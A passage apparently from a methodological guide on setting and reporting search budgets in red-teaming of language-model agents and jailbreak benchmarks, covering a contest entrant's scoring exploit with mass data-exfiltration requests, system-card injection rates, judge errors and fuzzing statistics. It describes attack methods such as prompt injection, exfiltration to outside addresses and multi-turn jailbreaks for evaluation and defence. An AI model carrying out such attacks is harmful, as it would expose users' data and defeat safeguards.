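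The software's documentation, JED's *Build Attacks, Test Guardrails, Evaluate Agents*, sets a budget of 1,800 seconds for the search. The program then returns a list of attacks, each made up of messages sent as the user. The evaluator replays each attack from a clean start and scores only the replay, so a false alarm during the search earns no points. According to the participant, every attack runs four times, on two models with two guardrails each, and one of the guardrails stays hidden until the end.

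An attack earns points for each type of violation it causes, plus two points if the agent's behaviour falls into a new cell, as in Go-Explore. The participant worked out from the code that sending secret data to an outside address is worth 16 points. The bonus brings the total to 18, which the leaderboard converts to 0.09.

The second set of notes, *AI Agent Security (Part 2)*, records what followed from this. The participant submitted lists of simple attacks, each asking the agent to make one web request, and the score rose in exact proportion to the length of the list:

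| Attacks returned | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|
| 500 | 45.0 |
| 530 | 47.7 |
| 620 | 55.8 |
| 621 | Timed out, scoring zero |

A slightly different wording allowed 626 attacks to finish, for a score of 56.34, while 630 timed out.

The participant observed the scores and timeouts but inferred the explanation for them. In the notes, the participant attributes the cut-off to a limit on replay time, estimates that limit at about 350 seconds, and concludes that generating the model's text takes most of the time. In the first set of notes, the participant had planned for around 9,000 seconds per model. The documented 1,800 seconds cover the search, so they do not establish how long the replays may take. Each result near the cut-off comes from a single run. In earlier tests, lists of 600 and 800 attacks both scored 36.0 instead of zero, so exceeding the limit did not always void an entry.

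### Why repetition beat depth

The contest's name and its tools suggest that the organisers wanted attacks that unfold over several steps, such as an email that leads the agent to open a file and then send its contents elsewhere. The scoring made such attacks a bad use of time. A violation counts once per replay however many times it occurs, while every extra tool call makes the replay longer. If each attack earns *v* points and takes *c* seconds to replay, a time limit of *T* seconds allows a total of

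*v* × *T* / *c* points.

The search for attacks should maximise points per second rather than the seriousness or ingenuity of each attack. One participant scored 32.4 with attacks that each sent data to eight addresses, and 36.0 with attacks that used one address. The eight-address attacks scored lower because each took longer to replay and earned no more points.

Deeper attacks could still be worthwhile, since one replay can trigger more than one type of violation. With the severities in the documentation and the participant's conversion to points, an attack that triggered all four types would score 46 points, about 2.6 times as many as the simple web request. It would be a better use of time than the simple request only if it took less than 2.6 times as long to replay and worked as reliably. Another entrant packed eight actions into each attack and scored zero, apparently because the agents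 never completed the instructions.

The bonus for new behaviour did not encourage variety either. Each new web address counted as a new cell, so hundreds of copies of one attack could each earn the two points. A signature in the Go-Explore study had a similar flaw. It included the wording of messages, so superficial differences counted as discoveries.

The score of 56.34 represents 626 successes, but they may all exploit one kind of weakness. The request came from the user's side and the agent didn't need to read any planted text, so the score isn't evidence about indirect prompt injection. The participant expected these attacks to fail if the hidden guardrail inspected outgoing data. The notes predate the final ranking, which depends partly on that guardrail.

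The participant proposes ranking entries by the lower of their scores on the two guardrails and awarding points for every distinct event within a replay. Ranking by the lower score would penalise attacks that exploit a gap in only one guardrail. Awarding points for every distinct event could just lead entrants to repeat a request within each attack, because eight requests to eight addresses would count eight times. Giving full points only for the first success of each kind would reward variety more directly, but the rules would have to define the kinds so that changing the address did not create a new kind.

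### Budgets in company reports

AI companies publish some of their attack tests in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks at release. In Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded more often when more attempts were allowed. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that a single attack on the model while it operated a computer, without external safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

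If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, 24 attempts would have been enough to break 99% of the scenarios. More than a fifth survived 200 attempts, so the scenarios must have varied greatly in difficulty. The percentages at 200 attempts exactly match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards protected three of them, which would be weak evidence of how much safeguards help in general.

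The same card reported no successes in 200 attempts against the model as a coding agent. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 2.09% against the newer Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against the June models. Opus 4.8 may have been more vulnerable than its predecessor, or Anthropic may have used a stronger attack or harder scenarios.

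The 0.41% is also hard to interpret without its denominator. If it is a rate per attempt, 200 attempts per scenario produced an average of 0.82 successes per scenario. Those successes could have occurred in as many as 82% of the scenarios or in fewer than 1%.

Anthropic's May card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one success. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack worked in any of 129 environments. By the rule of three, up to about 2.3% of similar environments could still be vulnerable to the same attacks at the same budget.

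Some cards also include results on Gray Swan's ART benchmark, which makes it easier to compare models over time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and close to zero for 100. In 2025, most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten queries, so this is a large improvement against attacks of that kind. Anthropic later reported an even better benchmark result for Mythos 5. But a low score on a collection of known attacks doesn't rule out a substantial success rate elsewhere. In the browser tests without safeguards, VentureBeat reported a rate of 5.9% per attempt for Mythos Preview.

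OpenAI has tested its models against known and newly generated attacks at different times. Its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reported a robustness score against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as email. VentureBeat pointed out that a higher score is better, unlike a higher attack success rate. An August update to the GPT-5.6 card used newer attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% on the Sol version, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The rate on Sol is about 75 times the rate for GPT-Red's direct attacks on that version.

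The autumn announcements mostly compare new models with old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in its summary that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported injection test. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of steps. These comparisons indicate progress, but readers can't use them to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

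Google DeepMind's swarm study gives more detail about Gemini 4 Argon, including the number of attempts, the attacker model and the fact that the usual defences were off. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) instead covers severe risks in four areas, including weapons and cyberattacks, along with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Prompt injection is not one of the four areas.

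The table shows what the figures quoted here disclose and what a reader cannot tell from them.

| Model and date | Reported result | Budget | Safeguards | Not clear from the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use: 17.8%, rising to 78.6% | 1 and 200 attempts | Off; 57.1% at 200 attempts with them on | Whether the attacks adapted |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Robustness score against known attacks | None attached to the score | Not clear | Resistance to new attacks |
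| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser: 31.5% | Rate per attempt | Off; 0.5% with them on | Attempts per environment |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Coding: 0.41%, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | Not clear | Share of scenarios broken |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Indirect injections: 3.77% | Rate per attempt | Not clear | Attempts per scenario |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | More robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol | None attached to the claim | Not clear | Resistance to indirect injections |
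| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | As good as or better than Opus 5 | None attached to the claim | Off in the agent tests | Success rates |
| Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026 | 13%, rising to 34%, adaptive attacks | 150 and 320 attempts per scenario | Off | The effect of safeguards |

None of these figures gives success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts together, as the ART benchmark did for its 19 models in 2025.

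A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note about tests of the model's alignment, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning applies equally to attack tests.

### Human variety, company access and controlled comparisons

Contests can turn up attacks that a single attacker model might never produce. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their contest into 27 strategies, and the ones that worked best on tool-calling agents were usually different from those that worked best on coding agents. Contests can still miss attacks, because hundreds of people can share the same habits and prizes can draw them all to the same easy targets.

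A company can run the same attacks on a model with its production safeguards on and off, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, and can test the model before release. Outside researchers usually have to attack whatever version the company offers them. But the company chooses which tests to publish, and outsiders who see only a headline percentage can't check whether a different budget would have changed it.

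Controlled experiments show the effect of additional attempts much better than contests do. The swarm study held the scenarios and the attacker model fixed, so the difference in results between 150 and 320 attempts reflects the additional search. In a contest, later attempts come from people who have learned from earlier ones, chosen new targets or entered after others gave up, so the straight line in Dziemian and colleagues' results can't show how many more scenarios participants would have broken in another week.

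Organisers could easily close part of this gap by publishing the number of attempts made before the first success for each model and scenario, or the total number of attempts where no attack succeeded. That would give a discovery curve for human attackers, although the mix of people would still change along it. Organisers could also assign some attempts at random. In the second contest, Gray Swan shuffled the anonymous model names for each participant, so the model selected by default was effectively random. Doing the same with scenarios would ensure that hard ones got their share of attempts.

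## Comparing results obtained with different budgets

With no safeguards in place, attacks broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 34% within 320. The attacks, scenarios and budgets all differed, so these figures don't show that Gemini is more resistant. Most research on when such comparisons are valid concerns chat jailbreaks. The statistical arguments in that research apply equally to agents, but the success rates it reports don't.

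### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, such as the chance that a method works on a new harmful request. They argue that comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are of the same kind (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its probability accurately (measurement validity).

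They compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one. A higher survival rate for the new drug would not show that it is better. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but comparing them would still be meaningless because they cover different periods.

Their main example is a 2023 paper that compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B. One method, which changed only the settings that control how random the model's replies are, scored 89%. The other, the gradient-based search GCG described earlier, scored 31%. But the first method generated 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply to its final text. With 392 replies, even a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed 98% of the time.

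An invented example shows how far the scoring rule alone can change a comparison:

| Attack | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30% chance in every scenario | 30% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| B: 5% chance in every scenario | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| C: always works in 30% of scenarios, never in the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If A were given one attempt and B fifty, B would appear to win by 92% to 30%, although A is better at every equal budget. C is better than B for an attacker with one attempt, but B is better for an attacker with ten, so comparing them at a single equal budget would still be misleading.

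Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated the 2023 experiment on Llama 2 with 49 replies per request under each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the replies became more random. Extra randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly higher, which greatly increased the chance of at least one success in 49 replies on those requests.

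They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, the best method scored 88% on the same model and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap of five percentage points means little. But a method that needs 50 tries should at least beat sending the unmodified request 50 times.

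### A protocol change that reversed a ranking

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changed the budgets of two attacks on the small open model Vicuna-7B. One attack wraps the harmful request in a fictional story, and the other rewrites the request over several rounds. The success rates cover 50 requests:

| Attack | Original budget | Success | Revised budget | Success |
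|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | 1 reply | 32% | 5 replies | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

The rewriting attack went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the number of replies can't explain all of this change, because the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one. Each revision builds on the last, so a search from one starting point may never reach the requests that a search from another would have tried.

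Having fewer starting points could explain nearly all of the rewriting attack's decline. If each search had an independent 16% chance of success on every request, five searches would succeed on about 58% of requests, close to the measured 64%. The same calculation gives 85% for five replies to the fictional story, well above the measured 66%, probably because some requests were much harder than others.

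The researchers ran the experiment only once and do not claim statistical significance, but the difference between 33 requests and 8 is too large for the choice of requests alone to explain.

### Attacks that need a generous budget

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of five jailbreaks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. It tests each attack on 159 harmful requests under two budgets. The generous budget keeps the settings from the attack's original paper and allows up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited budget allows ten exchanges, three retries per message and no restarts.

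They also varied the judge. Each attack came with its own judge model, and a stricter count required three judges to agree. The results on GPT-5 were:

| Attack | Generous, own judge | Limited, own judge | Generous, all three judges | Limited, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
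| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack, XTeaming and ActorBreaker lost between 12 and 36 points on each of the four targets when the budget shrank, as scored by their own judges. All three depend on trying again. Chain of Attack repeatedly returns to earlier points in the conversation, XTeaming restarts with a new strategy, and ActorBreaker switches between the characters it builds its questions around. Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door escalate gradually within one conversation, and neither lost more than eight points on any target.

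Changing the budget also reversed a ranking while the judges stayed the same. With all three judges agreeing, XTeaming beat Crescendo on every target under the generous budget, but Crescendo beat XTeaming on three of the four under the limited one. On GPT-4o, one of those three, XTeaming led 72.6% to 64.8% under the generous budget, and Crescendo led 67.3% to 59.8% under the limited one.

The researchers suggest that the attacks that lost their advantage search less efficiently. This is only partly fair, because the limited budget did not allow restarts. XTeaming might have done better with ten exchanges split between two short conversations. In a separate test that allowed repeated full runs, Crescendo's way of writing messages reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while XTeaming's took more runs to catch up.

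### False successes that build up

For some attacks, changing the judge affected the results more than changing the budget did. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when all three judges had to agree. A lenient judge inflates the success rate more as the number of attempts grows, because it may wrongly count any failed attempt as a success.

If a judge wrongly passes a share *f* of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *k* failures is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. For an error rate of 1%:

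| Failed attempts | Chance of a false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

Suppose an attack can really break 20 of 100 scenarios within 100 attempts, and the judge mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes. If those errors are independent, the judge would also record a false success in about 51 of the other 80 scenarios. The team would then report a success rate of 71%, and less than a third of those successes would be real. To keep the chance of a false success in a scenario below 5% over 100 attempts, the judge would have to err on fewer than about one failure in 2,000. The problem is smaller if the errors cluster, because a judge that always misreads the same few scenarios adds only those scenarios to the count, however long the search runs.

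*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that a judge's false positives can overturn a ranking of attacks. In one case, Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, had the highest success rate of the attacks compared. When the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were correct, Best-of-N had the lowest. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first.

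*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about repeated sampling. Two people checked 400 replies that a judge had marked as harmful, and the researchers then estimated the chance that at least one apparent success per request was real. False positives often affected repeated sampling less than single replies, because most runs contained several harmful replies. If 80% of positive verdicts are correct and a request has three of them, the chance that at least one is real is 99%, assuming independent errors. If sampling stops at the first apparent success, there is only one positive verdict and the chance is 80%.

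A judge's errors can also make one target look more vulnerable than another that is equally vulnerable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, but the judge reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This is because it catches 90% of real successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, so reporting only its overall accuracy would hide the problem.

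### What changes when the target uses tools

Checks by ordinary code, like AgentDojo's, avoid most of these errors. *SIR* (2026) uses such a check for agents that operate a computer and read instructions planted in forum comments. But exact checks can still use different definitions of success. In *SIR*, an attack counts only if the agent carries out the attacker's command while still pursuing the user's task. In Gray Swan's second contest, the agent usually also had to avoid revealing the action in its final reply. The same attack could therefore have different success rates under the two definitions, even if both are scored correctly.

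Tool use also changes how much computation an attempt involves. Damianakis and Psounis found that one method generated about 500 tokens per attempt and a rival about 11,500. Suppose a chat model adds 500 tokens per attempt as the target, and an agent working through a whole task adds 8,000:

| Target | Short method, tokens per attempt | Long method, tokens per attempt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 1,000 | 12,000 | 12 |
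| Tool-using agent | 8,500 | 19,500 | 2.3 |

Comparing methods at equal numbers of attempts is therefore fairer on agents than on chat models, but it still gives the long method more tokens. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success with the short method and 1.5% with the long method, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63% for the short method and 78% for the long one. With the same number of tokens as the long method, the short method could make 229 attempts against the agent, which would raise its chance to 90%.

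Tool calls add their own costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports these costs from tests of AI agents' security skills, not from injection attacks. In one set of tests, a web search cost half a cent, while a record of a website's past owners cost $1.29. In another, on hacking challenges, DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 145 tool calls per try and GPT-5.5 about 21, yet their total costs were similar, at $48.88 and $42.47. A limit on tool calls would have restricted DeepSeek far more than a limit on money.

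### Equal attempts, tokens or money

Giving every attack the same number of attempts is the simplest remedy, and it prevents the mistake in the Llama 2 comparison. However, it does not account for the computation between attempts or any training before them. Evaluators also have to decide what to equalise. In the Vicuna experiment, both attacks had up to five replies under the revised budget, but the rewriting attack also used the target to rewrite requests and check for refusals.

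Equal token or spending limits would account for more of this work, but prices change and a token from a small model takes less computation than one from a large model. Equal limits also don't guarantee equal use. Kassianik and colleagues allowed GPT-5.6 Sol $2.10 for each of 117 attempts at the hacking challenges, but it refused 106 times and the attempts cost $1.55 in total. It solved 9.4% of the challenges. In a later test, after OpenAI had verified the account, it solved 87.2%. The researchers don't attribute the whole change to verification, because the date and possibly the provider's systems had changed too.

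*Jailbreak Foundry* leaves the budgets unequal. It runs 30 attacks on ten models with one judge but keeps each attack's settings from its original paper, because a common limit might make an attack work in a way its inventors didn't intend. It then plots success against average tokens per query, which is how it identified PAIR and GTA, the two token-heavy attacks mentioned earlier.

Reporting the number of queries used matters most when success rates are close. In *AgenticRed* (2026), two automatically designed attack systems had success rates of 44% and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the first used 53 queries per success and the second used 736. A plot with one point for each attack still can't show whether the first system would overtake the second with a larger budget.

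*Jailbreak Foundry* also shows roughly how large a difference between papers must be to take seriously. Its re-implementations matched the published success rates almost exactly on average, but individual attacks were higher or lower by an average of 5.7 points. Rankings also varied by target. On GPT-5.1, methods that sample many independent variations did better than methods that learn from the target's replies (50.9% to 26.8%), but on GPT-4 they did worse (45.0% to 71.5%).

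### Discounting success by the steps used

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a score that gives less credit to successes that took many calls to the target. Their reason, which applies to agents too, is that each call gives the target's operator another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores

1 − *c*(*K*/*N*)²,

where *K* is the number of calls after the first, *N* is the maximum number of extra calls and *c* sets the size of the penalty. Menon and Cheng use *c* = 0.2, so a success is always worth at least 0.8. They publish the average score beside the ordinary success rate:

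| Attack on Zephyr-7B | Step limit | Success rate | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 250 | 53.0% | 45.1% |
| PAIR | 20 | 60.0% | 48.0% |

PAIR lost 12 points to the discount with a limit of 20 steps, while GCG lost only 8 with a limit of 250. On all three models, PAIR's score is exactly four-fifths of its success rate, which is the largest possible discount. This suggests that *N* was each attack's own limit and that every PAIR success was counted as taking all 20 steps. With *N* set to 250 for both attacks, PAIR would have lost about a tenth of a point. As applied, the score doesn't penalise an attack for having a larger limit.

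The choice of *c* can also change how attacks rank. An attack that succeeds on 60% of requests but always uses its full budget scores 48% with *c* = 0.2 and 42% with *c* = 0.3, while one that succeeds on 45% of requests at the first call scores 45% with either value. The score also excludes computation that doesn't call the target, and it counts GCG's steps the same as live calls, although an attacker can run them on a private copy of the model where no operator is watching.

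*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which studies users who misuse tool-using agents, instead measures the time to the first success. It uses survival analysis, a statistical method from medical trials, to draw discovery curves and derive a single robustness score that accounts for cost. The curves avoid any arbitrary penalty, but the single score again can't show that attack C does better early and attack B does better later.

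### Replaying one search under lower limits

The record of one long search can supply the results for shorter ones. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) runs jailbreak searches of up to five attempts and uses the same records to measure success within one and three attempts. It counts each failed search as five attempts and reports the tokens used for planning separately from those used for attacking.

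Kassianik and colleagues did the same with money. They replayed the records of completed hacking challenges and counted a try as failed once its spending passed $0.80:

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 shrinks from 36 points to 20 as the limit rises. Both columns come from the same attempts, so the change within each model can't be due to luck, as it could be if each limit had been tested separately.

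Replay works here because the agents didn't know their spending limit and so couldn't plan around it. But it can't predict results above the original limit. For example, the records of another model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, showed no gain beyond $0.80, but its attempts had a limit of $0.75, so the records can't show whether a higher limit would have helped.

Cutting each record off at 20 attempts would overestimate what a 20-attempt search could do if the original search carried lessons between scenarios, as Kurakin and colleagues' swarm did. The first 20 attempts at a later scenario would still use lessons that the swarm had needed 100 attempts to learn in earlier ones.

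## Setting and reporting a search budget

A team can replay a finished search to see what a smaller budget would have found, but not what a larger one would have found, so it has to choose its largest budget before it starts. The right size depends on what the team wants to be able to claim.

### Start from the claim

Suppose the team from the earlier example has hardened its email agent and wants to retest it in the same 20 scenarios. The team wants to detect any attack that works, on average, once in 200 attempts. By the rule of three, it needs about 600 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

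The goal leaves open how to spread the attempts over the scenarios, and three readings of it give very different budgets. The costs below use the earlier price of 2.6 cents per attempt and round the number of attempts up.

| What a clean result should support | Attempts per scenario | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over all scenarios, fewer than 1 attempt in 200 succeeds | 30 | 600 | $16 |
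| The search had a 95% chance of exposing a 1-in-200 weakness in any given scenario | 600 | 12,000 | $312 |
| It had a 95% chance of exposing every such weakness, even if all 20 scenarios had one | 1,200 | 24,000 | $624 |

The smallest test could easily miss a serious problem. If 2% of attempts succeeded in one scenario and none in the others, there would be a 55% chance that all 30 attempts in that scenario failed.

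### Fix the attacker's access and resources

Chouldechova and colleagues include the attacker's constraints, resources and information in the threat model, which describes the attack that a test represents. For the email agent, the team must decide whether the attacker can read the agent's replies, knows which tools it has, and can practise on a private copy of it.

The attacker's ability to practice matters most when setting the budget. An attacker who can send only 20 emails before an administrator notices may have rehearsed thousands of times using their own account. A limit of 20 attempts would then describe the final attack but not the search that produced it. If the attacker can't rehearse and never sees a reply, an adaptive search with full feedback overstates the threat.

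### Advice from software fuzzing

Researchers who test software with fuzzers have argued for years about how long to run them and how many times to repeat each run. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time in experiments with two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast. On the program nm, AFLFast led after six hours with a median of four crashes to AFL's zero, but AFL led 14 to 8 after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant.

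Single runs were also misleading. With a different starting file, one AFL run on nm found about 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians of 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. Klees and colleagues therefore recommend many runs of at least 24 hours each, a statistical test and a plot of results over time.

Many later papers ignored this advice. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 of them in *SoK* and found that 63% used no statistical test and 55% ran fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment. With three trials per method, the rank test that most fuzzing researchers choose can never produce a significant result. Six results can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even complete separation between the methods, in either direction, has a 10% probability of occurring by chance. With five trials each, there are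 252 ways and the probability falls to 0.8%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten trials, or a number calculated in advance, and runs longer than 24 hours if the curves haven't flattened.

The 24-hour figure doesn't transfer to agents. *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* (Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of more than a billion executions in 23 hours on one target program. At one attempt per minute, a search against an agent makes 1,440 attempts in a day. The advice to continue while the curve is rising still applies, as long as the limit is stated in attempts rather than hours.

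The advice on repeating runs also applies to agents. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues found that fixing a fuzzer's random seed does not make its runs identical, because small timing differences change which inputs it tries next. In nine repeats of a comparison of 11 fuzzers, the ranking stayed the same on only one of 22 programs. With agents, the language model's replies add further variation, as the three Go-Explore searches with the same seed showed.

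It is less clear how many repeats are enough. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that fuzzer rankings changed between 10 and 30 trials, and recommends prioritizing more trials over longer runs when resources are tight. In contrast, *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reports that cutting the number of trials from 20 to five did not change the conclusions about fuzzers. Both results can be right, because smaller differences between methods take more repeats to detect.

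More repeated runs can't make up for too few test programs. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly split each of two test suites into random halves and ranked fuzzers by the bugs they found in each half. The two halves' rankings agreed only weakly for one suite and moderately for the other, probably because bugs are rare. Successful injections against a robust agent are rare too, so a ranking of attacks from 20 scenarios might not hold in another 20.

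Uncounted work also makes comparisons unfair in red-teaming, as it does in fuzzing. Schloegel and colleagues found four papers that gave a new fuzzer time for preparation and then the same running time as its rivals. Training an attacker model before the first counted attempt likewise gives a red-teaming method extra work that its budget leaves out.

### Run a pilot

A small trial search should measure the cost of an attempt, how often the attacker model and the target refuse, and how much results vary between runs. To compare two attack methods, the team can use the variation to calculate the number of runs. The formula from the fuzzing study by Zhang and colleagues is

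runs per method ≈ 1.80 / [Φ(*P* / (√2 × *CV*)) − ½]²,

where *P* is the difference worth detecting and *CV* is the standard deviation between runs, both as percentages of the baseline's mean, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives a 95% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that isn't there. A difference as large as the standard deviation takes about 27 runs per method, and one half as large takes about 95.

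In the Go-Explore study's five runs with the full-intent signature, the standard deviation of the number of findings was 142% of the mean. With that much variation, detecting a doubling in findings would take about 50 runs per method, although the sample-size formula is only a rough guide for such skewed counts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using the pilot to choose test programs on which fuzzers clearly differ, rather than expecting researchers to run thousands of repeats. A team comparing attacks could similarly drop scenarios where every attack succeeds or every attack fails. But if the goal is to estimate how vulnerable an agent is, the team should keep every scenario, because dropping some after seeing the results would change the estimate.

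### A budget worked out in full

The email team's pilot consists of three runs of ten attempts in each scenario. Each attempt takes a minute and costs 2.6 cents, as before, and the attacker model refuses to write 10% of the attacks. The team chooses the middle claim in the table above and plans 12 runs of 50 attempts in each scenario, counting only attempts that reach the target.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
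|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reach the target | 20 × 12 × 50 | 12,000 |
| Attempts started | 12,000 / 0.9 | about 13,300 |
| Total search time | 13,300 minutes | about 222 hours |
| Wall-clock time, 60 searches at once | 222 / 60 | 3.7 hours |
| Money, with refusals at up to 1 cent each | $312 + $13 | about $325 |

The calculation assumes independent attempts, but an adaptive search revises its earlier texts, so 50 attempts may all be variations on one bad idea. Suppose outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.02. With the correction given earlier, 600 attempts in runs of 50 then count as about 303 independent attempts, and finding no successes rules out success rates above about 1% rather than 0.5%. Ruling out rates above 0.5% would take about 1,190 attempts per scenario in runs of 50, or about 710 in runs of ten, but the shorter runs would give the attacker model less chance to improve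 its texts.

The pilot may not contain enough successes to estimate this correlation. The team could estimate it on the unhardened version of the agent, which would also serve as a positive control. To avoid relying on a correlation, the team can count each run as one trial, as Kaur proposes. After twelve unsuccessful runs in a scenario, the chance that another run would succeed could still be as high as 22%. Neither calculation applies to a stronger attacker model.

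### When to stop

With a fixed limit, every scenario gets the same test, and the formulas for null results and smaller budgets apply directly. The drawback is that the search keeps attacking scenarios it has already broken, although the extra attempts show how reliably the attacks work.

Stopping each search at its first success saves the remaining attempts and still gives a correct discovery curve up to the budget limit. But it can make the estimated success rate per attempt much too high. If the true rate is 1% and every search runs until it succeeds, dividing one success by the number of attempts in each scenario and averaging the results gives about 4.7%. Dividing total successes by total attempts across all scenarios largely avoids this error.

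Another rule is to stop when the curve looks flat, for example after 100 attempts without a success. If an attack works on average once in 200 attempts, this rule would end the search before the first success 61% of the time. Klees and colleagues saw a similarly long lull in fuzzing, where AFL's median crash count on one program was still zero after 13 hours but about 40 after 20 hours.

A search for different kinds of successful attack can stop when the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind falls below a threshold. Before the first success, this estimate is zero because no kind has appeared exactly once, so the search would stop immediately. Checking the estimate after every attempt also tends to end the search when the estimate happens to be too low. Setting a minimum number of attempts and scheduling only a few checks reduces both problems.

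A team looking for weaknesses to fix can also weigh the value of a success against the cost of continuing. Noumi and colleagues derived such a rule for security tools after a scan that normally took less than an hour ran for six. They assume that the chance of a tool still running after time *x* falls in proportion to *x*⁻ᵅ. This is the same power law that some researchers found for chat jailbreaks, with attempts in place of time. After *k* failures, the next attempt succeeds with a chance of about α/*k*. If a success is worth *v* and an attempt costs *c*, the search stops being worthwhile when α*v*/*k* falls to *c*, so the best limit is

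*k* = α*v* / *c*.

With α = 0.5, a success worth $50 and attempts costing 2.6 cents each, the limit is about 960 attempts. This rule is good for planning repairs but not for supporting a safety claim, because a low *v* would justify a short search no matter how vulnerable the agent was.

The email team sets a limit of 12 runs in each of its 20 scenarios, with one condition for extending it. The team can run 60 searches at once, or three per scenario, so the 12 runs take four batches. If any scenario breaks for the first time in the last batch, the team runs four more batches in all 20 scenarios and reports the results at both limits. Extending only the scenarios that looked promising would give them more chances to break than the rest.

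Extending a budget can also show that further spending helps little. In tests of AI agents investigating security incidents, Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending limit per question for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

### Verify the findings

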